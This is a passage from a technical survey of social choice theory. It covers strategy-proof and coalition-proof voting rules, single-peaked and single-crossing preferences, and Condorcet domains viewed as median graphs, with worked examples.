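With two voters, the corresponding rule picks the point nearest to α on the path between their peaks. Chatterji and Massó consider the order in which x is above y when x lies on the path from y to α. They show that the semi-single-peaked rankings are exactly the strict rankings that are semilattice single-peaked for this order.

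Neither theorem implies the other. Separable preferences are rich in Chatterji and Massó's sense but produce no links. On the square, for instance, a voter who changes from 00 ≻ 10 to 10 ≻ 00 now wants the pool, so must also reverse the ranking of 01 and 11. Conversely, Chatterji and Massó give eight rankings of five alternatives on a line that satisfy the condition on links but not their own richness condition.

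The orders behind these theorems leave some comparisons free, but several rules together can settle them. Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026), in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains*, start with a tree and define one *extreme rule* for each leaf, a point with only one neighbour. The rule takes the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the peaks and picks its point nearest to that leaf. On a line, the two extreme rules pick the smallest and the largest peak. On any tree, each extreme rule is the supremum rule for an order with that rule's leaf at the top.

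Their theorem states that if every alternative is the peak of some ranking in the domain, then all the extreme rules are strategy-proof if and only if every ranking is single-peaked on the tree. To see why single-peakedness is necessary, suppose a voter with peak t prefers a to b, although b lies between t and a. There is a leaf for which a lies on the path from b to that leaf. If everyone else reports b, then under the rule for this leaf the voter gets b by reporting t and a by reporting a, so the voter gains by lying.

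This result needs a much weaker richness condition than the two earlier theorems and applies to both even and odd numbers of voters. However, it can only confirm or reject a proposed tree.

One can also look for a tree in the rankings without using a rule. Vannucci (2017), in *Tree-Wise Single Peaked Domains*, lets y lie between x and z if no ranking puts y last among the three, and gives two conditions under which this betweenness comes from a tree:

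- If each of x, y and z comes last among the three in some ranking, there is an alternative u, different from x, that no ranking puts last among x, u and y or among x, u and z.
- If no ranking puts y last among x, y and z, and none puts z last among x, z and w, then none puts z last among y, z and w.

The first condition is necessary for the rankings to be single-peaked on some tree. The two conditions together are sufficient, although the proof requires every alternative to be the peak of some ranking.

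For example, the rankings x-u-y-z, y-u-z-x, z-u-x-y and u-x-y-z are single-peaked on a star with u at the centre, but not on any line. On a line, one of x, y and z would lie between the other two, and no single-peaked ranking could put it last among the three. Each of the three is last in at least one of these rankings.

### All the rules on a semilattice single-peaked domain

The supremum rule is sometimes the only rule on its domain that is strategy-proof, tops-only, anonymous and unanimous. In *On Strategy-Proofness and Semilattice Single-Peakedness*, Bonifacio and Massó (2019) look for all rules with these properties on the domain of all semilattice single-peaked preferences for a given semilattice.

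If the semilattice has no top element, only the supremum rule qualifies. For example, the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 in their usual order have no top element, and the supremum rule picks the largest peak.

If there is a top element α, other rules are possible, but only if some alternative is comparable only to α and itself. A *quota-supremum rule* gives one such alternative x a quota smaller than the number of voters. It picks x if at least that many voters have x as their peak, and otherwise picks the join of all the peaks.

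Bonifacio and Massó first thought that these rules completed the list, but Huaxia Zeng found a counterexample. Suppose five voters choose among y, x and z, which lie on a line in that order, and the fixed ballots are y, y, y and z. The median of all nine ballots is y if at least two voters want y, z if at least four want z, and x otherwise. Both y and z therefore have quotas, which a quota-supremum rule does not allow.

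*Corrigendum to "On strategy-proofness and semilattice single-peakedness"* (Bonifacio and Massó, 2021) gives the correct list. It consists of the supremum rule and the *generalized quota-supremum rules*, which assign a quota to every alternative of this kind. At least one quota must be smaller than the number of voters n, and any two must add up to more than n, so that two alternatives cannot both reach their quotas.

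These rules are strategy-proof because a voter can never gain by helping an alternative x reach its quota. Suppose the voter's peak is p, and the outcome when the voter is honest is the join of all the peaks. This join is above p and below α, so the voter finds it at least as good as α by part 1 of the definition. The join of p and x is α, so α is at least as good as x by part 2. If the honest outcome is instead another alternative that has reached its quota without this voter's help, the voter cannot change it.

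On a star with the centre at the top, every outer alternative can have a quota. With five voters and quotas of three, an outer alternative wins if a majority wants it, and otherwise the centre wins. On the line from 0 to 1 with 0.5 at the top, no alternative can have a quota, since 0.2, for example, is below 0.3. Only the supremum rule remains, which is Moulin's rule with all n−1 fixed ballots at 0.5. Allowing preferences beyond the single-peaked ones therefore excludes all of Moulin's other rules.

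The supremum rule is strategy-proof only if every allowed preference is semilattice single-peaked. If a voter's preference has peak x but is not semilattice single-peaked, then the voter prefers z ∨ y to x ∨ y for some y and z. When the others all report y, this voter gains by reporting z instead of x.

### How much the assumptions contribute

In Chatterji and Massó's theorem, the richness condition depends on an order that comes from the rule, so we cannot tell whether a domain is rich until we have chosen a rule. Nehring and Puppe's richness condition and the one based on links do not refer to a rule, but both approaches assume finitely many alternatives.

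Chatterji and Massó reply that their condition also covers infinite sets and indifference. They show that it holds for the usual domains on lines, trees and grids, with the orders that the familiar rules generate. They acknowledge that it is sufficient but far from necessary.

They also show that without it, two alternatives may have no join. In a domain of five rankings of x, y, z, z̄ and w, a strategy-proof rule picks z when the peaks are x and y. In the recovered order, z and z̄ are both above x and y, but neither is above the other, so x and y have no join. The rule can pick z over z̄ only because no ranking in the domain with peak x ranks z̄ above z.

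The tops-only assumption is harder to avoid, because without it f(x, y) may not have a single value. Chatterji and Massó give an example, with four alternatives and five rankings, of a rule that is strategy-proof, anonymous and unanimous but not tops-only. When one voter's ranking is x-y-w-z, the outcome is y if the other voter's ranking is z-y-w-x and w if it is z-w-x-y, even though the other voter's peak is z in both cases. They find no single-peaked structure in this domain.

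Nehring and Puppe use the structure of a rich single-peaked domain to derive the tops-only property from strategy-proofness. Chatterji and Massó do not start with such a structure, and they leave open which general conditions on a domain would be enough for this derivation. They point out that they need only one tops-only rule to exist, not every strategy-proof rule to be tops-only.

When the number of voters is odd, they cannot split into two equal blocks, so the theorem needs another axiom, *invariance*. Suppose all voters but one are split equally between peaks x and y. Invariance requires the outcome to be the same whether the remaining voter's peak is x or y. With three voters on a line, a Moulin rule satisfies invariance only if its two fixed ballots coincide. The plain median violates it because the remaining voter decides between x and y.

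This is a serious limitation, because the axiom excludes majority voting, the best-known rule for odd electorates. Without the axiom, the existence of a rule can imply more about preferences. For example, if the plain median for three voters is strategy-proof, preferences must be fully single-peaked. Chatterji and Massó derive a more complicated condition for three voters without invariance, but could not determine whether it guarantees a well-behaved rule.

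They do not regard the restriction to even numbers of voters as a real drawback, because they want to find domains that allow good rules for electorates of every size. They think a domain that has such rules only for odd numbers would be too specific. Their condition on preferences is sufficient for every size, because the supremum rule always works.

Savaglio and Vannucci object that the order may have no natural connection to how voters see the alternatives. If the semilattice is not a median semilattice, semilattice single-peakedness is no longer linked to betweenness based on medians. For example, if the club that must admit at least one of A, B and C admits everyone who gets at least one vote, the order is inclusion and the join is the union, but "A alone", "B alone" and "C alone" have no median.

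The link to distance can also be lost. A semilattice is *graded* if each alternative can be given a level so that every step up raises the level by one, and Savaglio and Vannucci use these levels to measure distance. Suppose two routes lead from a bottom element p to a top element t, one through a and then b, and the other through c. The first route has three steps and the second has two, so no such levels exist.

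Semilattice single-peakedness here disagrees even with betweenness based on shortest paths, though Savaglio and Vannucci allow that the two still agree. The join of a and c is t, so a voter with peak c must find t at least as good as a. The shortest path from c to a goes through p, not t, so a voter who judges alternatives by how many steps they are from c on the way to a would have no reason to put t ahead of a.

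This objection does not affect the theorem, which describes what voters' preferences must be like if the rule is strategy-proof. But it weakens the case that the theorem confirms Gul's conjecture, because those preferences may be single-peaked only with respect to an order that no voter has in mind.

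## Convexity and manipulation by groups

Strategy-proofness protects a rule only against voters who act alone. A rule is *coalitionally strategy-proof*, or resists groups, if no group of voters can misreport together and get an outcome that every member strictly prefers. A single voter counts as a group, so this property implies ordinary strategy-proofness. A group can also include everyone, so a rule that resists groups never picks an outcome when all voters prefer another possible one, as Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2007) point out in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*. Majority voting on the cube fails this test, since three residents can end up with a pool, a library and a park when all three would rather have nothing.

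### Lines and trees

On a line, no group can manipulate a tops-only, strategy-proof rule, as Moulin noted in 1980. In the committee with peaks 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, a group can raise the median above 3 only if at least one member replaces a ballot of 3 or less with one above 3. That member's peak is 3 or less, so 3 lies between the peak and any higher outcome, and the member prefers 3 to that outcome. The same reasoning applies to a group that wants a lower outcome, and to all of Moulin's other rules.

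In 1994 Danilov extended both parts of Moulin's work to trees. When voters may have any strict single-peaked ranking on a tree, the tops-only, strategy-proof rules are the iterated medians of ballots and constants, and all of them resist manipulation by groups. His proof uses *interval monotonicity*, the condition that when a voter reports x, the outcome lies between x and any outcome the voter could get with another ballot.

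In *Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules*, Vannucci shows that if all intervals are convex and voters may have any unimodal preference, including preferences with ties, a tops-only rule is strategy-proof exactly when it is interval monotonic. This equivalence does not depend on trees or medians, although intervals in trees have an additional property.

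### Interval anti-exchange

The property is *interval anti-exchange*, the version of anti-exchange for intervals from the discussion of convex geometries:

if x and y are different, x lies between v and y, and y lies between x and z, then x lies between v and z.

Vannucci proves that every tops-only rule that is strategy-proof on the domain of all unimodal preferences also resists manipulation by groups, provided that the space satisfies this condition, its intervals are convex, and the only point between x and itself is x.

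The proof first shows that if several voters change their ballots and the outcome moves away from u, then u lies between the old and new ballots of at least one of them. Change the ballots one at a time and stop when the outcome first moves, from u to some w. Let p and q be the old and new ballots of the voter whose change moved it. By interval monotonicity, u lies between p and w, and w lies between u and q. By interval anti-exchange, u therefore lies between p and q.

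Now suppose the honest outcome is u, and a group can obtain some v that all its members prefer.

1. The group can also obtain v if every member simply votes for v. When one member switches from their lie to v, the new outcome must lie between v and the old outcome, which is v too. So it is still v, and the other members can switch in the same way.
2. Compare the honest ballots with these ballots for v. The outcome moves from u to v, so u lies between the peak of some member and v.
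3. A voter with unimodal preferences cannot rank u below both their peak and v. That member therefore likes u at least as much as v and does not gain.

Step 3 works for single-peaked preferences too. In *Weakly unimodal domains, anti-exchange properties, and coalitional strategy-proofness of aggregation rules*, Vannucci (2016) also states the equivalence for smaller domains that are rich enough.

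Like lines and trees, convex sets in Euclidean space satisfy interval anti-exchange if "between" means "on the straight segment between". This is because the property's two assumptions force all four points onto one line. The vacuous betweenness satisfies the property trivially.

In some of these spaces the theorem has little to apply to. Under the vacuous betweenness with three or more alternatives, the only strategy-proof rules are constant rules and dictatorships, which are obviously immune to manipulation by groups. For Euclidean spaces of two or more dimensions, Vannucci observes that very little is known about which rules are strategy-proof when voters may have any unimodal preference. Taking the median of each coordinate is not strategy-proof on this domain.

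A more useful case is a cluster of towns, each directly linked to all the others, with a road leading out of one of them. Although three towns in the cluster have no median, James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra found rules for such networks that are neither constant nor dictatorial. These rules choose voter 1's peak if it is in the cluster. Otherwise they choose a median on the stretch of road between that peak and the cluster. By Vannucci's theorem, no group of voters can manipulate these rules.

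### Trading votes on the square

Savaglio and Vannucci show how the equivalence breaks down on the square {0,1}². A committee of five sets the requirements for a senior corporate post. The first digit is 1 if candidates need strict formal qualifications, and the second is 1 if they need high seniority. The members have these preferences:

- Voters 1 and 2: 10 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ~ 01
- Voters 3 and 4: 01 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ~ 10
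- Voter 5: 00 ≻ 10 ≻ 01 ~ 11

Each requirement gets two votes out of five, so majority voting gives 00. If the first four voters all report 11, both requirements pass with four votes, and all four prefer the result. Voters 1 and 3 can get the same result on their own, because if they report 11 and the others report honestly, each requirement gets three votes. Voter 1 supports a seniority requirement they do not want in return for voter 3's support on qualifications.

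Interval anti-exchange rules out this kind of trade. The property fails here because it would require 00 to lie between the old and new ballots of voter 1 or voter 3, and no other point lies between 10 and 11 or between 01 and 11.

The outcome 00 is efficient, like every majority outcome on the square. But efficiency only rules out gains by the whole electorate, and here four voters gain at the expense of the fifth.

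The same deal also works without ties, for example with the single-peaked rankings 10 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 01 and 01 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 10.

A distributive lattice that is not a chain has two unordered elements, x and y, which form a copy of the square together with x ∧ y and x ∨ y. Savaglio and Vannucci conclude that chains are the only bounded distributive lattices for which every strategy-proof rule, on the lattice and on each of its sublattices, also resists manipulation by groups.

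The failure also occurs in spaces without medians. In a *Hamming graph*, each alternative is a list of choices, such as a site and an architect for a new school, and neighbours differ in one choice. If there are at least two choices and one of them has three or more options, some triples of alternatives have no median. Suppose voter 1 chooses the site and voter 2 chooses the architect. Neither can gain by acting alone. But if voter 1 cares mostly about the architect and voter 2 mostly about the site, both may gain by each picking the option the other prefers.

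| Space | Do any three alternatives have a median? | Does every strategy-proof rule resist groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Line or tree | yes | yes |
| Vacuous betweenness, three or more alternatives | no | yes |
| Euclidean space of two or more dimensions, with straight segments | no | yes |
| Distributive lattice that is not a chain, such as the square | yes | no |
| Hamming graph with two or more choices, one of them with at least three options | no | no |

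Medians are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for this equivalence. They make majority voting on properties consistent and strategy-proof, but they do not stop voters from trading support on different properties.

Among finite median spaces, majority voting resists manipulation by groups only on trees. If a majority preferred some y to the median, they could all vote for y and get it, so a median rule that resists such manipulation always picks a Condorcet winner. Buechel showed that only trees guarantee a Condorcet winner under single-peaked preferences, and Vannucci proved the same for unimodal preferences.

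### A weaker condition, and how far it is necessary

Interval anti-exchange is sufficient for the equivalence, but Vannucci does not show that it is necessary. He proposes a weaker necessary condition, *minimal anti-exchange*, which excludes four points arranged like the corners of a square. A space violates it if there are points x, y, z and v such that:

- x and z both lie between y and v, and y and v both lie between x and z;
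- neither x nor y lies between v and z, and neither x nor v lies between y and z.

The proof uses a rule for choosing among these four points in which, in effect, voter 1 decides one digit of the outcome and voter 2 decides the other, as with the site and the architect. If voter 1's peak is v and voter 2's is y, the outcome is x. But both voters may prefer z, and they can get it by swapping ballots.

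This argument has a gap when the space contains other points, because the rule may not extend to them. The 6-cycle violates minimal anti-exchange with x = 1, y = 2, z = 4 and v = 5, and the 2016 paper lists among the failures graphs that fit into a cube and are not trees. But interval monotonicity requires the set of possible outcomes to be gated, and on the 6-cycle the only gated sets are single points, pairs of neighbours and the whole cycle. The strategy-proof rules are therefore constant rules, votes between two neighbours and dictatorships, and no group can manipulate any of them. Minimal anti-exchange is necessary if the equivalence must also hold when voters choose from only some of the alternatives, but it is not necessary for every space taken as a whole.

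### No anonymous rule on most lattices

Savaglio and Vannucci prove that, under mild conditions, no other anonymous rule resists manipulation by groups where majority voting fails to. Their theorem concerns bounded distributive lattices with at least two *atoms*, which are elements directly above the bottom element. On the cube, the atoms are 100, 010 and 001.

Take two atoms x and z, and consider the four alternatives 0 (the bottom element), x, z and x ∨ z. No anonymous, tops-only rule resists groups if:

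1. each of these four alternatives wins for some ballots that name only these four, and
2. swapping x and z on all such ballots also swaps them in the outcome.

The result holds both when voters may have any unimodal preference and when they may have any single-peaked one.

To see why, let x be "pool only" and z be "library only". By condition 2 and anonymity, each project needs the same number of votes, q.

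- If q is at most half the number of voters, let one half want only the pool and the other half only the library, with one voter who wants neither if the total is odd. The town builds both. If everyone prefers nothing to both, they all gain by voting for nothing, except the odd voter, who votes for it already.
- If q is more than half, let q − 1 voters want only the pool and one voter only the library, while the rest want neither. The town builds nothing. If the first q voters prefer both projects to nothing, they can all vote for both and get them.

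A low quota thus tempts voters to block each other's projects together, and a high quota tempts them to pass both.

Condition 1 is essential, because if the town settles the library question in advance and votes only on the pool, the rule is anonymous and resists manipulation by groups. On the square, condition 2 is unnecessary if every alternative can win and voters may have any strict single-peaked ranking. A rule that resists groups must then be efficient, and majority voting with an odd number of voters is the only efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof rule there.

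### Conditions on preferences instead of the space

Other economists have looked for conditions on the domain that do not involve betweenness. Le Breton and Zaporozhets call a domain rich if it meets the following condition. Suppose a preference P in the domain ranks y above x, and y is the peak of some preference in the domain. Then the domain also contains a preference with peak y that ranks x strictly above every other alternative that P ranks no higher than x.

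On such a domain, a strategy-proof rule resists manipulation by groups if every possible outcome is the peak of some preference in the domain. The rule need not be tops-only. Suppose honest reports produce x, but a group can obtain y by misreporting, and all its members prefer y. We then replace each member's preference with the new one that has y as its peak.

- Starting from the honest reports, the outcome stays at x. If a member's change moved it to some w, then either the original preference ranks w above x, and a voter with that preference would gain by reporting the new one, or the new preference ranks x above w, and a voter with the new preference would gain by reporting the original.
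- Starting from the lies that produce y, the outcome stays at y, because each member who switches now has y as their peak and could still obtain it by lying.

Both routes end at the same profile, which is a contradiction.

Rich domains in this sense can be very small. The four rankings a-b-c-d, b-c-d-a, c-d-a-b and d-a-b-c, which follow the same cycle from different starting points, form one. The domain of separable preferences is not rich, however, as the ranking 10 ≻ 11 ≻ 00 ≻ 01 shows. A voter with this ranking prefers 11 to 00, so richness would require a preference with peak 11 that ranks 00 above 01. But any single-peaked voter with peak 11 ranks 00 last.

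*Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) also gives conditions on domains that make the two properties equivalent for all rules. Vannucci discusses one of these conditions, *sequential inclusion*, in detail. For a given profile and two alternatives y and z, it concerns the voters who prefer y to z. Voter i is linked to voter j if j prefers y to every alternative that i ranks no higher than z. Sequential inclusion requires a link in at least one direction between any two of these voters, and no cycles of one-way links.

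Strict single-peaked rankings on a line always satisfy this condition, but unimodal preferences with ties may not. For example, two voters might rank the points on a scale from 1 to 4 as 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ~ 4 and 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ~ 4. Both prefer 2 to 4, but neither is linked to the other, because each voter's favorite is tied with 4 in the other's ranking.

If these are the only two preferences allowed, groups can manipulate. Savaglio and Vannucci's strategy-proof rule picks 2 for the reports (1, 3) and 4 for the reports (3, 1). Two voters whose peaks are 3 and 1 therefore get 4, and both gain by swapping their reports. If voters may have any unimodal preference on the line, this rule is no longer strategy-proof and the equivalence holds, even though the same pair of preferences still violates sequential inclusion. Interval anti-exchange covers this case because it relies on the size of the domain. Conditions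 on preferences, however, can cover domains with no useful betweenness.

*Preference reversal*, which Kfir Eliaz introduced in 2004, is a condition on the rule itself. It requires that whenever a change in reports moves the outcome from x to y, some voter's report changes from preferring x to preferring y. If a group's lie moves the outcome from x to y, only its members' reports change, so at least one member truly prefers x to y. *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness* (2020) shows that for strict preferences this condition implies resistance to manipulation by groups, and that the two are equivalent when only two or three alternatives can win.

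## Betweenness between rankings, single-crossing preferences and Condorcet domains

So far, we have defined betweenness on the alternatives and required voters' preferences to respect it. We can also define betweenness on the preferences themselves, without assuming any structure on the alternatives. A ranking Q *lies between* rankings R and R′ if it keeps every comparison on which R and R′ agree. John Kemeny introduced this definition in 1959. Jean-Michel Grandmont used the same idea in 1978 to study majority rule, and economists often call Q an *intermediate* preference.

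For example, abc and bca agree only that b is above c, so the rankings between them are abc, bac and bca. The rankings abc and cba disagree on every pair, so all six rankings of three alternatives lie between them. This notion of betweenness is the one given by the property space with the properties "a above b", "b above c" and so on. As in judgment aggregation, the six rankings form a 6-cycle, in the order abc, bac, bca, cba, cab, acb.

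### A Condorcet cycle is a missing median

The rankings abc, bca and cab have no median. A median would have to put a above b, because abc and cab both do. It would also have to put b above c, like abc and bca, and c above a, like bca and cab. No ranking can satisfy all three conditions. If three voters have these rankings, the majority preferences are the same three comparisons, which form a Condorcet cycle.

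The same reasoning applies to any three rankings. Clemens Puppe and Arkadii Slinko note in *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single Crossing Property* that three rankings have a median exactly when majority voting among them does not cycle. The median is then the majority's ranking.

A Condorcet domain is a set of rankings on which majority voting never cycles. In 1966 Amartya Sen showed that these are the domains that satisfy *value restriction*. This means that among any three alternatives, at least one is never ranked first of the three, never ranked second, or never ranked last by any ranking in the domain.

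Suppose an odd number of voters produces a cycle in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter ranks the three alternatives abc, another bca and a third cab. A cycle in the other direction requires acb, cba and bac. A domain that lacks at least one ranking from each of these two groups therefore cannot produce a cycle among a, b and c when the number of voters is odd.

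Each ranking in the first group agrees with each ranking in the second on the position of exactly one alternative. For instance, abc and acb both put a first, abc and cba both put b second, and abc and bac both put c last. No other ranking puts the shared alternative in that position. Removing one ranking from each group therefore leaves rankings in which some alternative never occupies a certain position, which is value restriction.

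The three versions of the condition correspond to familiar types of preferences:

- *Never last.* If preferences are single-peaked on a line, the middle one of any three alternatives is never last.
- *Never first.* If each voter instead has a worst point and prefers alternatives further from it, the middle one is never first.
- *Never second.* Suppose a family chooses between two beaches and a museum, and everyone ranks both beaches above the museum or both below it. The museum is then never second. Economists call preferences *group-separable* if every set of two or more alternatives divides into two blocks in this way.

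Value restriction is necessary only if majority voting must work for every group of voters from the domain. Puppe and Slinko (2025) point out in *Condorcet Domains* that a particular group can include voters with the rankings abc, bca and cab and still avoid a cycle, for example if more than half of the group has the ranking abc.

### Single-crossing preferences

Sometimes it is easier to order the voters than the alternatives. Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, mention ordering voters by income, productivity or ideology. A set of rankings is *single-crossing* if we can list them so that every two alternatives switch places at most once along the list. For any two alternatives a and b, the rankings that put a above b then all come before, or all come after, those that put b above a.

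Saporiti and Tohmé illustrate this with a model of income tax. Apart from a constant, a voter's utility from a tax rate t is

g(t) + d·t,

where g is the same for everyone and d is higher for people who can effectively work less. Raising the rate from t to t′ changes utility by g(t′) − g(t) + d(t′ − t), which increases with d. If one voter prefers the higher rate, so does everyone with a higher d. The preferences are therefore single-crossing whatever the shape of g, but they may not be single-peaked.

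Suppose the possible rates are a = 10%, b = 30% and c = 50%. Let g be 0, −1 and 0 at these rates, and let each step up add d to a voter's utility.

| d | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −3 | −4 | abc |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | acb |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | cab |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | cba |

Each pair of rates switches places once from top to bottom. But each of the three rates is last in some ranking, so these rankings are not single-peaked on any line.

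Single-peaked rankings may also fail to be single-crossing. In an example from Saporiti and Tohmé, three voters have the rankings abdc, dbac and bacd, which are single-peaked on the line c, a, b, d. If the rankings were single-crossing, they could be listed so that the middle one agreed with at least one of the others on every pair of alternatives. But only abdc puts a above b, only dbac puts d above a, and only bacd puts c above d, so none of them can be in the middle.

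Majority voting also differs between the two kinds of preferences. The majority ranking of these three voters is badc, which none of them has. If preferences are single-crossing and the number of voters is odd, the majority ranking is always that of the middle voter in the list. When this voter prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side of them, and together they are a majority. Elkind and colleagues credit this *representative voter theorem* to Paul Rothstein.

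### Condorcet domains as median graphs

Single-crossing domains are the simplest case of a result by Puppe and Slinko. They call a Condorcet domain *closed* if it contains the majority ranking of any odd number of voters whose preferences are in the domain. For example, {abc, bca, cba} is closed. Adding a missing majority ranking to a Condorcet domain never creates a majority cycle, so every Condorcet domain can be extended to a closed one.

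A domain is a closed Condorcet domain exactly when every three of its rankings have a median in the domain. Such a domain is a median space whose properties are comparisons such as "a above b". The result about three rankings implies that a closed Condorcet domain contains these medians. The converse holds because majority voting on properties among an odd number of voters never produces contradictions in a median space.

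We can draw the domain as a graph by joining neighbours, which are pairs of rankings with no third ranking of the domain between them. In a closed Condorcet domain, as in any median space, an element lies between two others exactly when it is on a shortest path between them in this graph. The graph is therefore a *median graph*, in which any three vertices have exactly one median.

The graph alone does not determine whether a domain is a Condorcet domain. The rankings abc, cab, cba and bca form a cycle of four points, which is a median graph, but they include the three rankings of the Condorcet cycle. In the graph, abc is on a shortest path from cab to bca, but it is not between them in the ranking sense, because both rank c above a and abc does not.

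Puppe and Slinko also show that every finite median graph comes from some closed Condorcet domain. They build the graph in steps from a single point. At each step, they replace one alternative with two copies that are next to each other in every ranking. Some rankings put the first copy above the second, others do the reverse, and the rankings where the graph expands appear in both versions.

In this representation, single-crossing domains are the *chains*, graphs whose points form a single row. They are also almost the only domains in which some voter always has the majority's ranking. If a ranking in a closed Condorcet domain has three neighbours, it is their median, so when three voters hold the neighbours' rankings, none of them has the majority's ranking. If no ranking has three neighbours, the graph is a chain or a cycle. The only exception is the cycle with four points, because no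 other cycle is a median graph. The domain {abc, acb, cba, bca} is an example.

A closed Condorcet domain that contains a ranking and its reverse is a distributive lattice, with one of these rankings at the bottom and the other at the top. The single-peaked rankings on a line are an example, because they include the order of the line in both directions.

### Which trees can be maximal

A Condorcet domain is *maximal* if adding any other ranking would allow cycles. Median graphs include all trees, but Puppe and Slinko prove that if the graph of a maximal Condorcet domain is a tree, it must be a chain.

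Suppose the graph is a tree and a ranking R has three neighbours. Each neighbour must differ from R by one swap of adjacent alternatives, because otherwise we could add a ranking between the two and still have a tree. Of any three such swaps, at least two have no alternative in common. Making both of these swaps in R gives a new ranking that orders every three alternatives in a way that already occurs in the domain, so by value restriction we can add it without allowing cycles. The domain was therefore not maximal.

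For example, the rankings acbd, abdc and bacd each differ from abcd by one swap, so the four form a star with abcd at the centre. Swapping both a with b and c with d in abcd gives badc, which forms a square with abcd, abdc and bacd when added to the star.

Not all chains are maximal either. Take a single-crossing domain that we cannot enlarge without losing the single-crossing property. It is a maximal Condorcet domain exactly when every two successive swaps along the chain have an alternative in common. The following two chains show the difference:

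- abcd, acbd, acdb, adcb, dacb, dcab, dcba. The swaps are bc, bd, cd, ad, ac and ab. Each shares an alternative with the next, so we cannot add any ranking.
- abcd, abdc, badc, bdac, bdca, dbca, dcba. The first two swaps, cd and ab, have nothing in common, and neither do the fourth and fifth, ac and bd. Making each of these pairs of swaps in the opposite order adds bacd and dbac, for a total of nine rankings.

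### How many rankings a domain can contain

A Condorcet domain on four alternatives can contain at most nine rankings. Puppe and Slinko credit Ki Hang Kim and Fred Roush with finding a domain of this size in 1980. Their example disproved the conjecture that no Condorcet domain contains more rankings than the single-peaked domain.

A single-crossing domain on m alternatives has at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 rankings, because each step along the list must swap at least one pair that has not swapped before. Elkind and colleagues give this bound and show it is attainable for every m.

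| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked on a given line | Single-crossing, at most | Largest Condorcet domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 720 | 32 | 16 | 45 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 128 | 29 | 224 |

Maximal Condorcet domains can be much smaller than the largest one. The four rankings adbc, bacd, cbda and dcab form a maximal domain, and maximal domains with only four rankings also exist for every larger number of alternatives. Puppe and Slinko (2024) report in *Maximal Condorcet domains. A further progress report* that there are 18 kinds of maximal domain on four alternatives, counting domains as the same if they differ only by renaming the alternatives or reversing every ranking.

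The exact maximum size of a Condorcet domain is known only for up to eight alternatives. Karpov, Markström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains*, used a supercomputer to find the largest known domains for 9 to 25 alternatives. They also proved that the maximum for m alternatives grows at least in proportion to 2.198ᵐ, compared with 2ᵐ⁻¹ for the single-peaked rankings. Because the maximum has an exponential upper bound, the share of all m! rankings in even the largest domains approaches zero as m grows.

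The size of a domain is a poor measure of how much freedom it gives voters, although people look for large domains partly because they seem to give more. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the average number of swaps needed to turn a random ranking into the nearest one in the domain. If this average is small, most voters can find a ranking in the domain close to their own.

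For six alternatives, there are 256,895 maximal domains of different kinds. This measure of diversity has a correlation of only 0.345 with the size of a domain, but 0.714 with the number of triples in which some alternative is never second. A group-separable domain has the highest diversity.

Domains that are single-peaked on a tree guarantee only a Condorcet winner, but they can be as diverse as the set of all rankings in the limit as the number of alternatives grows.

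### Strategy-proof rules on Condorcet domains

Puppe and Slinko show that every closed Condorcet domain has many strategy-proof rules. Under these rules, as under voting by issues, each comparison "x above y" has its own winning coalitions. These coalitions must satisfy the Intersection Property, which ensures that the winning comparisons always form a ranking in the domain. Each rule then picks the top alternative of that ranking.

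No voter gains by lying. Suppose an honest report leads to a group ranking with x on top, a lie leads to one with y on top, and the voter prefers y to x. Then the voter's true ranking and the group ranking after the lie both put y above x. The group ranking after the honest report lies between these two, so it also puts y above x, which contradicts x being on top.

For their result on rankings with ties, Savaglio and Vannucci assumed that voters have single-peaked preferences over entire group rankings. Here voters may care only about which alternative wins.

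On single-crossing domains, the anonymous rules of this kind are the ones Alejandro Saporiti found in 2009. Elkind and colleagues report his result for maximal single-crossing domains. A rule for n voters is anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof exactly when it takes the median of the voters' peaks and n−1 fixed ballots, each naming an alternative that is first in some ranking in the domain. The median is based on the order in which these alternatives appear at the top along the chain.

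In the second chain above, the top-ranked alternatives are a, b and d, in that order. If three voters have the rankings abcd, bdac and dcba, the plain median is b. If we add two fixed ballots at b, then a wins only if all three voters rank it first.

In the first chain, only a and d are ever ranked first. Every anonymous, unanimous and strategy-proof rule on this domain is a vote between a and d with some quota, although it contains seven rankings of four alternatives.

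Puppe and Slinko leave open whether their construction gives all anonymous strategy-proof rules on every closed Condorcet domain.

Saporiti's result assumes that each voter can report any ranking from a fixed list. Saporiti and Tohmé require only that the reported rankings together be single-crossing, so the false rankings a voter can report depend on what the others report. They show that the plain median is strategy-proof and that groups cannot manipulate it either. Both results still hold when only some of the alternatives are available.

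### One betweenness property for many domains

Roy and Sadhukhan (2020), in *A Unified Characterization of the Randomized Strategy-Proof Rules*, return to betweenness on a line of alternatives but apply it only to alternatives that are the peak of some ranking in the domain. If such an alternative a lies between a voter's peak and b, the voter must rank a above b. Voters can rank the alternatives that are never peaks in any order among themselves.

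If every alternative is a peak in some ranking, the condition is ordinary single-peakedness. It also covers all single-crossing domains if we place the alternatives on the line in the order of the first ranking in the list. Suppose a voter's peak is p, and a lies between p and b.

- If b is on the far right, the first ranking puts a above b. So does any ranking with peak a, and one such ranking comes later in the list than the voter's. Since a and b switch places at most once, the voter ranks a above b.
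- If b is on the far left, the first ranking puts b above a. A ranking with peak a comes earlier in the list than the voter's, so a and b have already switched places by then, and again the voter ranks a above b.

A single-crossing domain is therefore also single-peaked if every alternative is first in some ranking. In the tax example, b is never first, which is why the preferences could be single-crossing without being single-peaked.

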